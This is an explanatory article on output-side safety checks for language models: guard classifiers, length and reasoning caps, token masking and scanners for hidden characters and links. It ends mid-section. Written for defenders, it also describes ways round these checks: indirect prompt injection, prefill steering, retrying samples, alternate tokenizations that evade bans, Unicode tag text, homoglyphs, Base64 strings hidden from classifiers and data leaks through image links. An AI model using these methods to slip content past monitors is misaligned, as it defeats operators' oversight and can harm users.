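# Output-side defences on language models: length limits, token filters, perplexity thresholds and guard classifiers

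## How a model writes text and where its output can be checked

A large language model continues the text it is given, such as a question, an instruction or a document. Chat assistants, coding tools and AI agents all rely on this ability. Output-side defences act on the text the model produces. Some cap its length or forbid particular words. Others reject statistically unusual text or use a second model to check for unsafe content. Input-side defences act earlier, on the request. Most production systems now have classifiers for both input and output, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), a report on an output classifier that anyone can download.

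The way a model generates text affects how much these defences can catch and how much freedom they leave someone who wants a particular output.

### One token at a time

The unit a model reads and writes is the token: a word, part of a word or a symbol. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Meta's Llama 1 models have 32,000, to take the example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). To write the next token, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. If token $v$ has score $z_v$, its probability is

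$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the most probable token to 88% and leaves the last with 0.2%. Raising it to 2 gives 55%, 33% and 12%. No temperature reduces a token's probability to zero, so developers almost always cut off the improbable tail as well, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, usually 0.9 to 0.95. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the third token in the example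 drops out and the other two have probabilities of 73% and 27%. With k = 1, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

The software appends the drawn token to the text, the model computes a fresh set of scores, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole response $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to a context $c$ is therefore a product, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to turn scores into text, write roughly as

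$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token. The model stops writing when it samples this token or when the text reaches a maximum length set by the operator.

Each token, once drawn, becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a few early words can influence the whole answer. The loop that generates the tokens is ordinary software around the model, so an operator can intervene between any two tokens.

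By default, OpenAI's servers finish a GPT model's entire output before sending any of it. On request, they stream the output, sending pieces while the model is still writing so that users don't have to wait as long. A piece can start or end in the middle of a word, like "ello frien", an example in Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a documentation page for the Claude models. OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes moderation harder because a partial answer is harder to evaluate than a complete one.

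### Steering, and who does it

Steering means pushing a model's output toward a chosen text or kind of text. Most steering is harmless. Every request steers the output, because it is part of the context $c$ on which all the probabilities depend. Wang and colleagues note that small changes of wording can shift a model's performance considerably. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that deliberately steers the model into producing what its safeguards should prevent.

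Text from third parties can also steer a model. An assistant that browses the web or reads a user's documents takes in text the user didn't write, some of which may be instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its strongest models, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in outside content is meant to redirect the model. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with this model. This is a large improvement, but about one attack in five hundred still worked, before any output check was applied.

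Some interfaces let a developer supply the opening words of the response, which the model then continues as if it had written them. Because each token's probability in the product above depends on the tokens before it, these opening words can strongly influence the rest of the response. The technique has legitimate uses. For Claude models up to version 4.5, Anthropic recommends it for resuming an answer after a broken connection. From version 4.6 on, Anthropic has developers put the partial text in a user message and ask the model to continue, so the text arrives as part of a request.

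Sampling settings give less precise control because they cannot select a particular text, but a higher temperature makes improbable continuations more common. Because sampling is random, repeating a request also raises the chance of getting a harmful answer at least once. If each try independently had a 1% chance of producing one, a hundred tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests account for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

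Operators also steer models, often for safety. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Operators who control the model itself can also add vectors to its internal activations or change the token scores directly, which ordinary users of a hosted service cannot do. Wang and colleagues' survey describes DExpert, a method used to make text less toxic. It compares the scores of an "expert" model with those of an "anti-expert" and favours tokens that are likely under the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. In the survey's general form, the new probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(z^+ + \alpha(z^+ - z^-))$, where $z^+$ is the wanted scores, $z^-$ is the unwanted scores, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

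### Why check the answer at all

Screening requests is not enough, because harmful answers can also come from requests that look harmless. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, where the response turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A conversation may also escalate so slowly that each message looks acceptable. OpenAI builds some of its self-harm and violence tests on this pattern, with no single message revealing the user's intent. Screening the user's request also misses instructions planted on a web page, because they are not part of that request.

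A harmful request can also get a harmless answer. If someone asks for arson techniques, an answer that refuses or explains how investigators establish the cause of a fire harms nobody. Only the answer can do damage, and the result of the steering has to appear there, whichever channel the attacker used. A check on the output can therefore work without information about the attacker's method, at least as long as the harmful content is recognisable in the text.

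The request still matters, because a line that announces a recipe is fine after a question about bread but alarming after one about nerve agents. Many output classifiers therefore use the request as context but score only the response.

### Where a check can act

The first check can happen before the software draws a token. Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, so they cannot appear. Developers also use masking to force a format, for instance by allowing only tokens that keep the output valid computer-readable data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists this use as a decoding strategy. A length limit acts in the same loop, where the software counts tokens and stops at the maximum. Neither method requires judging what the text means.

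Checks that do judge meaning need some text to work on, and the question becomes how much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe the options as schedules. For a response of $n$ tokens, a guard can run after every token, at times $1, 2, \dots, n$; at the end of each sentence; or once, at time $n$. Each time it estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe, given the request $x$, and acts if

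$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_t) \ge \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold, the score above which the check acts.

A streaming classifier is a model that runs after each token, judging the response repeatedly as it is written. It can stop harmful text soonest, but with the least evidence. A response that opens with the first thing needed to synthesise a compound could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, and those opening words don't show which.

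Waiting for the end of a sentence gives the classifier a complete thought to judge. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a buffer holds each sentence until the guard has passed it. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the user notices little delay after the first one. Commercial tools tend to run the check after a set number of tokens or characters instead. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a page on software for adding such checks, gives a default of 200 tokens per chunk, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk so that the guard can still read a sentence split across the boundary as a whole. The default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* is 50 characters. A 600-token answer would need 600 guard decisions on the per-token schedule and three on NVIDIA's default.

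Once the response is complete, every kind of check can run on it. Guard classifiers, which are models trained or prompted to judge whether a text is unsafe, have the full context at this point. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. An exchange classifier judges the response together with its request. Simpler scanners search for patterns, and a perplexity threshold rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for streaming products, where the operator must either hold back the whole response until the check finishes or let the user read unchecked text. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the full output, so they cannot be used to check a response mid-stream.

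Whether to show text before or after checking it is a separate decision from how often to check, and vendors' defaults differ. NVIDIA's software shows each chunk before checking it, so a user has already received any text the check blocks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a service that scans each chunk before delivery unless the developer chooses faster delivery. A comparison of two deployments that both "filter streamed output" should therefore establish which order each one uses.

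A check that runs after delivery can't prevent harm from that response, but it can limit harm from later ones. Operators review logged conversations and take action against accounts. In its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI describes blocking a user's identifier from all later requests to GPT-5 models after suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The weakness is that a blocked person can open a new account, and OpenAI tells developers to prevent this.

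### Counting the errors

Except for simple rules such as a length limit, all these checks make mistakes, and the same few numbers describe those mistakes. The table shows results for one classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, on XSTest-Response, a test set of 446 responses to benign requests that sound risky. The counts are calculated from the error rates that Lenin and colleagues report.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
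|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| Safe responses | 20 | 348 | 368 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unsafe responses that the check flags: 73 of 78, or 93.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags: 20 of 368, or 5.4%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 73 of 93, or 78.5%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number,

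$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which here comes to 85.4%. It is high only when both are high.

Lowering the threshold moves responses from the "passed" column to the "flagged" column in both rows, so the check catches more harmful responses but also interrupts more harmless ones. No threshold avoids this trade-off. A good threshold can also become outdated. For example, OpenAI tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its moderation scores as it updates the underlying model.

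Precision also depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are, so a figure from a test set can be misleading about a real product. In XSTest-Response, more than one response in six is unsafe. If only 100 of 100,000 responses were unsafe and the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would catch about 94 of the 100 and raise about 5,400 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Everyday traffic contains fewer borderline cases than XSTest, so the real false-positive rate would probably be lower, but false alarms on this scale are why operators of large services care so much about fractions of a percent. They are also why OpenAI, in areas such as biology, uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to flag anything in the area of concern, then has a slower reasoning model review what they flag.

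Recall also carries over poorly from one benchmark to another. With the same thresholds, HaloGuard 2.0 misses 6.4% of the unsafe responses in XSTest-Response and 30.1% of those in WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial requests. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy, with a few counted under more than one heading. Because some of the measured error doesn't come from the classifier, a gap of a point or two between rival classifiers is weak evidence that one is better.

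Judging a response seems to be harder than judging a request, even though the harm lies in the response. Kavumba and colleagues trained a single model to judge both. On WildGuardTest, which has labels for both, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 89.5 on requests and 77.8 on responses. Lenin and colleagues found a wider gap on the same set with two separate classifiers of equal size, with an F1 of 95.9 on requests and 71.9 on responses.

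## Limits on output length

The output check that requires the least computation is a maximum number of tokens, $N$, at which the software stops the model. This cap controls cost and delay well but is much less effective against harmful content.

### How a cap works

The limit $N$ is normally not included in the context, so the model writes as it would without a cap. A response that ends within the limit keeps its original probability. If a response runs past the limit, the caller receives only its first $N$ tokens, and the probability of receiving a given truncated text is the combined probability of every response that begins with those $N$ tokens.

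Unlike a token cap, an instruction such as "answer in two sentences" is part of the context, so it shifts the probabilities from the first token on, and the model usually produces a short, complete answer. But nothing enforces the instruction. OpenAI lists hard token caps separately from softer controls such as verbosity settings, clear instructions and examples. It also lists stop sequences, strings that end the response as soon as the model writes one of them. A developer can sensibly use an instruction and a cap together, because the instruction usually keeps answers short and the cap cuts off any that run too long.

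The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, also limits output length, even if nobody sets a cap, because the prompt and the response must fit into it together. vLLM is a program for running language models on one's own servers. In *Output truncated without reason*, a thread on its forum, a user asked why replies kept breaking off. The answer was that the user had misspelt the name of the cap setting, and that a long prompt might also have filled the 4,096-token window.

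When a response hits a limit, the service labels it. OpenAI gives it the status "incomplete" and names the token maximum as the reason, even if the context window was what ran out. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes separate labels for the two cases, and a third for a response that ended naturally. In vLLM the label is "length". These labels are not errors. Anthropic's service returns a truncated response as an ordinary success, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as complete. If the service streams the response, the label comes at the end, when the user has already read the text.

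### Limits on hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, and these tokens also count towards the output limit. OpenAI's maximum covers the reasoning, the visible answer and some invisible formatting tokens. In earlier models, the number of tokens generated was the same as the number the customer received. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, OpenAI employee Atty explained that the company renamed the setting for its first reasoning models because existing programs might have relied on the two numbers being equal.

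Reasoning can now use up a tight cap before the answer starts, so the customer pays for the reasoning and receives no text. In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported replies that contained only reasoning items and no message. *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a post on Google's forum, shows the same kind of empty reply from a Gemini model. OpenAI says reasoning typically takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which is more than 80 times the length of a 300-token answer. A cap that large does little to limit the visible text, because a question that needs hardly any reasoning leaves almost the whole allowance for the answer.

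A separate limit on reasoning avoids this problem. vLLM counts the tokens in the reasoning section and, once they exceed the budget, forces the tokens that close the section. The model must then answer from the reasoning it has done, with tokens still reserved for the answer. Operators should test that the limit is enforced. According to a vLLM forum thread, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, that version accepted a reasoning budget without applying it, and only later versions enforce the setting.

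Commercial services have moved from exact budgets for reasoning tokens to effort levels. According to Vercel, a hosting company that also provides access to many models, Google's Gemini 2.5 takes a number of reasoning tokens, where 0 turns reasoning off and −1 leaves the amount to the model. Gemini 3 and later models take a level instead. Google Cloud describes the lowest level, "minimal", as being as close as possible to a zero budget. For Claude models up to version 4.5, testing software published by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has to translate effort levels into token budgets, from 2,048 tokens for "minimal" to 32,000 for the highest setting. Anthropic's newer Claude models accept the effort level directly.

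OpenAI says its effort setting "guides the model" on how much to think, so it is closer to a request for brevity than to a cap. Of the two settings, only the overall token maximum guarantees a limit for these models.

Hidden reasoning also affects which text an output check can scan. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the service returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries of the reasoning. vLLM's *Reasoning outputs* shows the reasoning returned in a separate field. An operator who displays that field but scans only the answer would show users unchecked text.

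### What a cap bounds

Limiting a system's output doesn't necessarily limit the work it does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to slow AI systems down, distinguishes caps on the work entering a stage of computation from caps on the results leaving it. One example is object detectors, which propose many candidate boxes around things in an image and then filter out duplicates. In one evaluation of four attacks, lowering the maximum number of final boxes from 300 to 10 reduced the output from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the software applied this maximum after the filtering, so the result doesn't show that the detector did any less work.

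In text generation, each output token takes one decoding step, and the software stops decoding at the maximum length. A cap on output therefore also limits the decoding work.

Suppose a service's usual reply has 300 tokens and its cap is 4,096. The longest possible reply then takes $A = 4096/300 \approx 13.7$ times as many decoding steps as the usual one. If decoding normally accounts for a share $f = 0.8$ of the total response time, and the rest stays the same, Gu and colleagues' first-order model gives an overall slowdown of

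$$1 + f(A-1) = 1 + 0.8 \times 12.7 \approx 11$$

The real figure would be slightly higher, because each new token has a longer text to take into account than the one before.

The same model shows how low a cap has to be to meet a deadline. With a usual response time $T$ and a deadline $D$, a reply is late only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For example, a system might have a usual reply time of 6 seconds and a deadline of 30 seconds. Replies of up to 1,800 tokens would arrive in time, but a 4,096-token cap would let some take over a minute. No attacker can push one reply's decoding past the cap. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack does reach the limit, the reported slowdown mostly reflects how the operator set the limit. Many operators set it high. NMTSloth looked at 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length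 of a typical translation.

A cap on output length doesn't limit the computation used to read the prompt, known as prefill. A request to summarise a 100,000-token document in ten words stays well under the cap but still takes a lot of computation.

A cap on each model call doesn't limit the total output of an AI agent, which calls its model repeatedly and uses tools between calls. Fifty calls at a cap of 4,096 can produce about 205,000 tokens. If every call also processes everything the agent has written so far, that adds about 5 million input tokens, though saving intermediate results can avoid much of this work. Agent software therefore adds limits for the whole task. The agent-building framework Strands Agents has one limit for each model call and others for output tokens, total tokens and turns across the agent's loop of calls. Anthropic pauses a request that uses its server-side tools,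 such as web search, after ten rounds by default. The developer can send the paused response back to continue, so a developer who wants a firm limit on the whole task has to count the continuations too.

Users of a shared server can also slow each other down. According to Gu and colleagues, the Fill and Squeeze study found that long outputs alone mattered less than direct pressure on the scheduler and on the memory that holds each conversation's intermediate results. A per-response cap limits how long one request can occupy that memory, but many requests at once can still fill it.

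The security organisation OWASP lists this family of problems among ten major risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers denial of service, where the system becomes too slow or fails, and "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up the bill of an operator who pays by use. It also covers the mass collection of outputs to build a copy of the model. OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas and rate limits for each user, timeouts, and restrictions on queued actions. None of its fifteen recommendations names a maximum number of output tokens, which is odd because that setting directly limits the cost of a single response. The emphasis on quotas still makes sense, because a cap on each response does not limit the number of requests.

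### Replies that do not end

Models can generate runaway output even when no one is attacking them. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) compared their coding model with small reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a noticeable share of prompts, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never wrote the marker that ends the reasoning section. Without a cap, they would fill the whole context window with reasoning and score close to zero. The team gave every reasoning model in the comparison a budget of 32,000 tokens, which they call generous but arbitrary because Qwen publishes no official budget.

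Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because the larger Qwen models end their reasoning much more reliably. The tests also used greedy decoding, which may have contributed because it gives a model that falls into a loop no random chance of leaving it.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides excessive output into two kinds. In overthinking, the text stays on the task and the model would eventually stop, but it adds little of use, as when a model reasons at length about 2 + 3. In unbounded drift, the text no longer follows the task, or the model fails to stop normally, and it repeats itself or keeps extending its answer. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and one can turn into the other. Drift also reinforces itself, because once a model begins to repeat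 something, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly (Xu and colleagues, 2022, as reported in the survey).

A token cap stops both kinds of excess, but only after the model has used its whole allowance. More specific methods are meant to act earlier. For drift, Zhang and colleagues describe RecurrentDetector, which monitors the model's internal activations for repeating patterns and halts generation when it finds a loop. They also describe PD3F, which schedules requests to protect the server and raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Gu and colleagues list its reported access capacity, a measure of how much demand the service can still handle, as up to 500% under adversarial load.

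For overthinking, the software can stop once further reasoning no longer changes anything. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do this with a simple test. After each paragraph of reasoning, their software temporarily adds the end-of-reasoning marker and looks at the probabilities $p_i$ for the next token, the first token of the would-be answer. It computes their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

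which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a 99% favourite with one rival gives 0.06. The software keeps a running average $M$ of these values and a running variance $V$, and updates them after every paragraph:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(H - M)^2$$

With $\alpha$ around 0.2, the variance reflects roughly the last five paragraphs. When the variance falls below a chosen threshold, the model stops reasoning and answers. Low variance means that the entropy has settled, so the rule can also end the reasoning when the model is still as unsure as before.

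On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME-2025, the method used 12–22% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Each test takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. A small model can run the test for a large one. In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped a 70-billion-parameter one, and a local 4-billion-parameter model stopped Claude 3.7, whose probabilities were not available.

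The EAT rule needs no training. Other researchers have trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict when the model can stop. The EAT paper concedes that a trained classifier could outperform the rule if it generalised ideally to new questions, but such a classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

Training can also teach models to write less. Kojic and colleagues lowered the reward for responses that came close to the maximum length. In the version of Mellum 2 meant to answer directly, they also penalised stray reasoning marked by words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

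These savings are averages on ordinary questions. Someone who deliberately prolongs a response has reason to avoid the conditions that trigger an early stop. Gu and colleagues note that statistical stopping rules reduce expected compute but don't bound the worst case. The EAT procedure still has a hard maximum in its loop.

### What truncation costs

A cap that is too low cuts off useful, harmless responses. These are its false positives, and an operator can estimate their share from past traffic. TrackShield, a defence for video-tracking systems reviewed by Gu and colleagues, sets its caps at the 99th percentile of normal counts. A chat service that followed this rule would cut 1% of ordinary replies, or 1,000 a day if it sent 100,000.

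The harm from cutting off a model's output depends on what is lost. An essay missing its final paragraph is a nuisance, but a program can't read structured data that is missing its closing bracket, which at least makes the failure obvious. Anthropic warns that the limit can also interrupt a tool call, the structured text a model uses to request an action such as a search or a calculation, and tells developers to repeat the request with a higher limit.

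Truncation can be worse when the remaining output is still usable, because it can make a safe answer unsafe. For example, a script may delete old files in its first half and write their replacements in its second. If the length limit removes the second half and the rest still runs, the user loses the files. Similarly, medical advice may give a dose first and then say who must not take the drug, so a cut after the dose removes the warning.

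Gu and colleagues make the same point about systems in general. A cap or timeout turns delay into missing results, so the operator has to measure both. In AESOP, a study of attacks on a chain of models, the defences left the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

Developers can reduce the harm by checking the stop label on every response. Anthropic suggests adding a visible notice to a truncated reply or asking the model to continue. For code and tool calls, it is safer to run nothing from a response that hit its limit.

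### Length and harmful content

A cap limits how much detail one response can hold. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 300 tokens come to about 225 words, too few for a long technical procedure. A low cap can also cut off a response before it turns harmful, as with the answer about pesticides that began describing a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

But 225 words are plenty for a threat, a stolen password or someone's home address, and an agent can delete a folder with a command of a few tokens. Even a low cap permits an enormous number of different texts, so it hardly restricts someone steering toward a short one. The cap also doesn't change how a response begins, so a model that would have started on a harmful answer still does.

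A cap on each response does not limit the total output of a conversation, because the model can continue a long answer in its next response. Anthropic's documentation includes sample code that asks the model to continue after each cut, for up to three responses of 4,096 tokens, or 12,288 in all. Developers need this for ordinary long documents. An operator could instead count tokens per user or per conversation, but a person with several accounts would have several allowances.

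How well a length limit works also depends on who sets it. Users of a finished app have to accept the app developer's cap, but a developer who calls the model directly can choose any cap up to the provider's maximum. That maximum is therefore the only length limit the provider can rely on against such a developer.

A cap clearly helps in supporting other checks. A guard classifier that runs only on the complete response starts after at most $N$ tokens and processes no more than that, which limits both its computation and the delay for the user.

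It is harder to say how much safer shorter answers are. Gu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues collect results on how length limits affect delay, energy and service capacity, and the EAT experiments measured tokens and accuracy. None of these measures shows whether shorter answers are less harmful.

The Mellum 2 report contains some indirect evidence. Kojic and colleagues ran HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, on models in two variants, one that answers directly and one that reasons first and so generates far more text.

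| Model | Harmful answers, direct variant | Harmful answers, reasoning variant |
|---|---|---|
| Mellum 2, before reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Mellum 2, after reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 6.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7% | 48.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5% | 70.0% |

The harmful share rose in three cases and fell in three, so generating more text didn't make the models consistently more or less harmful. This is weak evidence about length limits, since much of the extra text is reasoning and the variants can differ in training as well as length. A direct test would be to cut each of a set of harmful answers at several lengths and have experts judge how much the remaining text would help someone who wanted to do harm.

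## Banned tokens, unusual characters and pattern scanners

Besides limiting length, an operator can forbid the model from generating particular tokens, or search its text afterwards for unwanted strings and characters. These checks are predictable and take little compute, but they depend on a text's spelling rather than its meaning.

### Masking

Masking zeroes the probabilities of a banned set of tokens $B$ and then, like top-k sampling, rescales the rest:

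$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in B} P(u)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Banning the first reduces its probability to 0, and dividing the other two by their sum, 0.4, raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. In practice, the software sets the banned token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which then gives it a probability of zero. Some services let developers add a number to a token's score instead. At temperature 1, adding −100 multiplies the token's odds by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which effectively bans it.

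The probabilities of the surviving tokens all grow by the same factor, 2.5 in the example, so they stay in the same three-to-one ratio. If the banned token had a probability of 0.99, the factor would be 100, and very rare continuations would become fairly common.

### Why banning a token does not ban a word

Banning a token can block more words than intended. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to rid models of overused phrases, gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to block that word also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. The team tested such bans on Google's Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. With the longest list, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

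A narrower ban waits until the word is nearly complete. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a mask that blocks only the last token of a banned sequence, and only when the earlier ones have just appeared. For banned sequences $s^{(j)}$ of length $L_j$, the banned set at step $t$ is

$$B_t = \left\{\, s^{(j)}_{L_j} \;:\; (w_{t-L_j+1}, \dots, w_{t-1}) = (s^{(j)}_1, \dots, s^{(j)}_{L_j-1}) \,\right\}$$

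The model can then write "cat" whenever it likes, and loses "atonic" only directly after "cat".

This mask covers only one way of writing the word. Depending on the vocabulary, a model can write "cat" as one token, as "ca" and "t", as "c" and "at", or as three single letters. A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ places to cut, so up to $2^{n-1}$ token sequences produce it, or up to 256 for "catatonic". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Capital letters and a preceding space usually add further tokens for the same word.

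When no token is banned, a model rarely uses the other token sequences for the same text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the standard tokenization of a text is in practice the most likely one, with a probability very close to that of all tokenizations together. But masking the standard sequence raises the probability of the others. If the banned token had a probability of 0.99, a fragment that starts one of these other sequences goes from one chance in 10,000 to one in 100. Models also get around bans with small spelling changes and related word forms, according to a 2023 benchmark by Jon and colleagues that Paech and colleagues cite.

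### Checking the decoded text

A filter can instead decode the tokens into characters and search the resulting text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents the tokenizations of a string as paths through a graph, all of which decode to the same text. One search of the decoded text therefore covers every tokenization, and it does not flag "cat" when the banned word is "catatonic".

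The drawback of scanning for patterns is that the software can find a string only after the model has generated it. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built then returns to where the string began, lowers the probability of its first token and generates again. It suppressed every pattern on the lists, with writing quality slightly above the unmodified model's, but the repeated generation cut speed by 69–96%.

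In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared token bans with word bans in the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using five related ones. They transcribed 194 Italian cards and had two open models write the descriptions. Masking banned every token that forms the start of a forbidden word's stem or begins with the whole stem. The word check compared the stem of each completed word with the forbidden stems and backtracked if it found a match. The table gives the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules.

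| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Token mask | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Word check | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Gemma obeyed the rules 34.0% of the time with neither an instruction nor a ban. Most of the failures under the mask and the word check occurred because the model wrote the target word itself, which was not on the list of forbidden words.

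The descriptions also sometimes still conveyed their targets. When Gemma guessed the word from its own description, the right answer was among its ten most likely first tokens in 17.0% of cases under the word check and 11.3% under the instruction. If an operator bans the name of a poison, the model can still describe the poison in other words.

### Unusual characters, strings and links

Some tokens and characters hardly ever belong in an ordinary reply. They can hide content from a reader or another check, or make a program that receives the text do something unintended.

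Control tokens mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the end of a response. If one model's output becomes another's input, a stray control token could make the second model treat part of the text as a new instruction. The operator can mask every control token except those the model needs in order to end its response, close its reasoning or call a tool. Ordinary characters can also spell out a control token, so the software should remove that string from the decoded text or have the next tokenizer read it as plain text.

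Other vocabulary entries rarely appeared in the training data, often because the developers built the vocabulary from a different collection of text. The model has learned little about these tokens, and its behaviour after one can be erratic. Top-p sampling already excludes most of them. An operator who controls the model can also list them in advance and mask them with little loss, since other tokens can usually spell the same strings.

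Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, includes many invisible characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on a linguistics blog, shows a set of them that matches the ordinary letters, so a whole sentence can be hidden inside another. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists hiding data and making malicious code look harmless among their uses. If a model's response contains hidden text, anyone who copies the response into another program copies the hidden text too.

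Scanners detect invisible characters by their Unicode category. Protect AI's *Invisible Text Scanner*, a page on the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, describes a filter that removes format, control, private-use and unassigned characters. The toolkit applies it to prompts, but the same test works on responses. The filter needs exceptions for line breaks and tabs, which are control characters, and Protect AI's *Changelog* records a fix in April 2024 to let them through. It also needs exceptions for some format characters, which join the parts of some emoji and affect the shape of words in Persian and several Indian scripts.

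Some Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters look the same but are different Unicode characters, so a banned word that mixes them can look normal to a reader but fail to match the banned string. Unicode assigns most characters to a script, so a filter can flag any word that contains letters from two scripts. It can also convert look-alikes to a single form before it searches for banned strings.

A long encoded string can hold a password or a passage that the recipient can decode but a guard classifier can't read. Base64, for instance, encodes any data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. A scanner can look for such strings by measuring the entropy of their characters. Hexadecimal text, which uses 16 symbols, has at most 4 bits of entropy per character, and Base64 has at most 6, so each needs its own threshold. Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner* combines an entropy test with patterns for known kinds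 of key.

Links can leak private data in their addresses. Some chat windows load linked images automatically, so a request containing a customer's details could reach an outside server without a click. Protect AI's *Malicious URLs Scanner* describes a small classifier that scores each address for malware, but not for whether it contains private data. Lakera's *Malicious Links* describes a commercial detector that flags every domain outside the million most popular, unless the operator has allowed it. Anyone can publish on many popular domains, so a short list of approved domains is safer against leaks.

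Protect AI's *URL Reachability* scanner could itself leak data, because it sends a request to each address in the output to see whether the page exists. If an address contains stolen data, the request delivers that data to the server. An operator who wants this check should run it only on domains already on an approved list.

### Characters per token

Tokenizers offer another way to spot encoded text. They give common strings a token of their own, so ordinary English needs few tokens and scrambled English needs many. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turn this into a filter with a single number:

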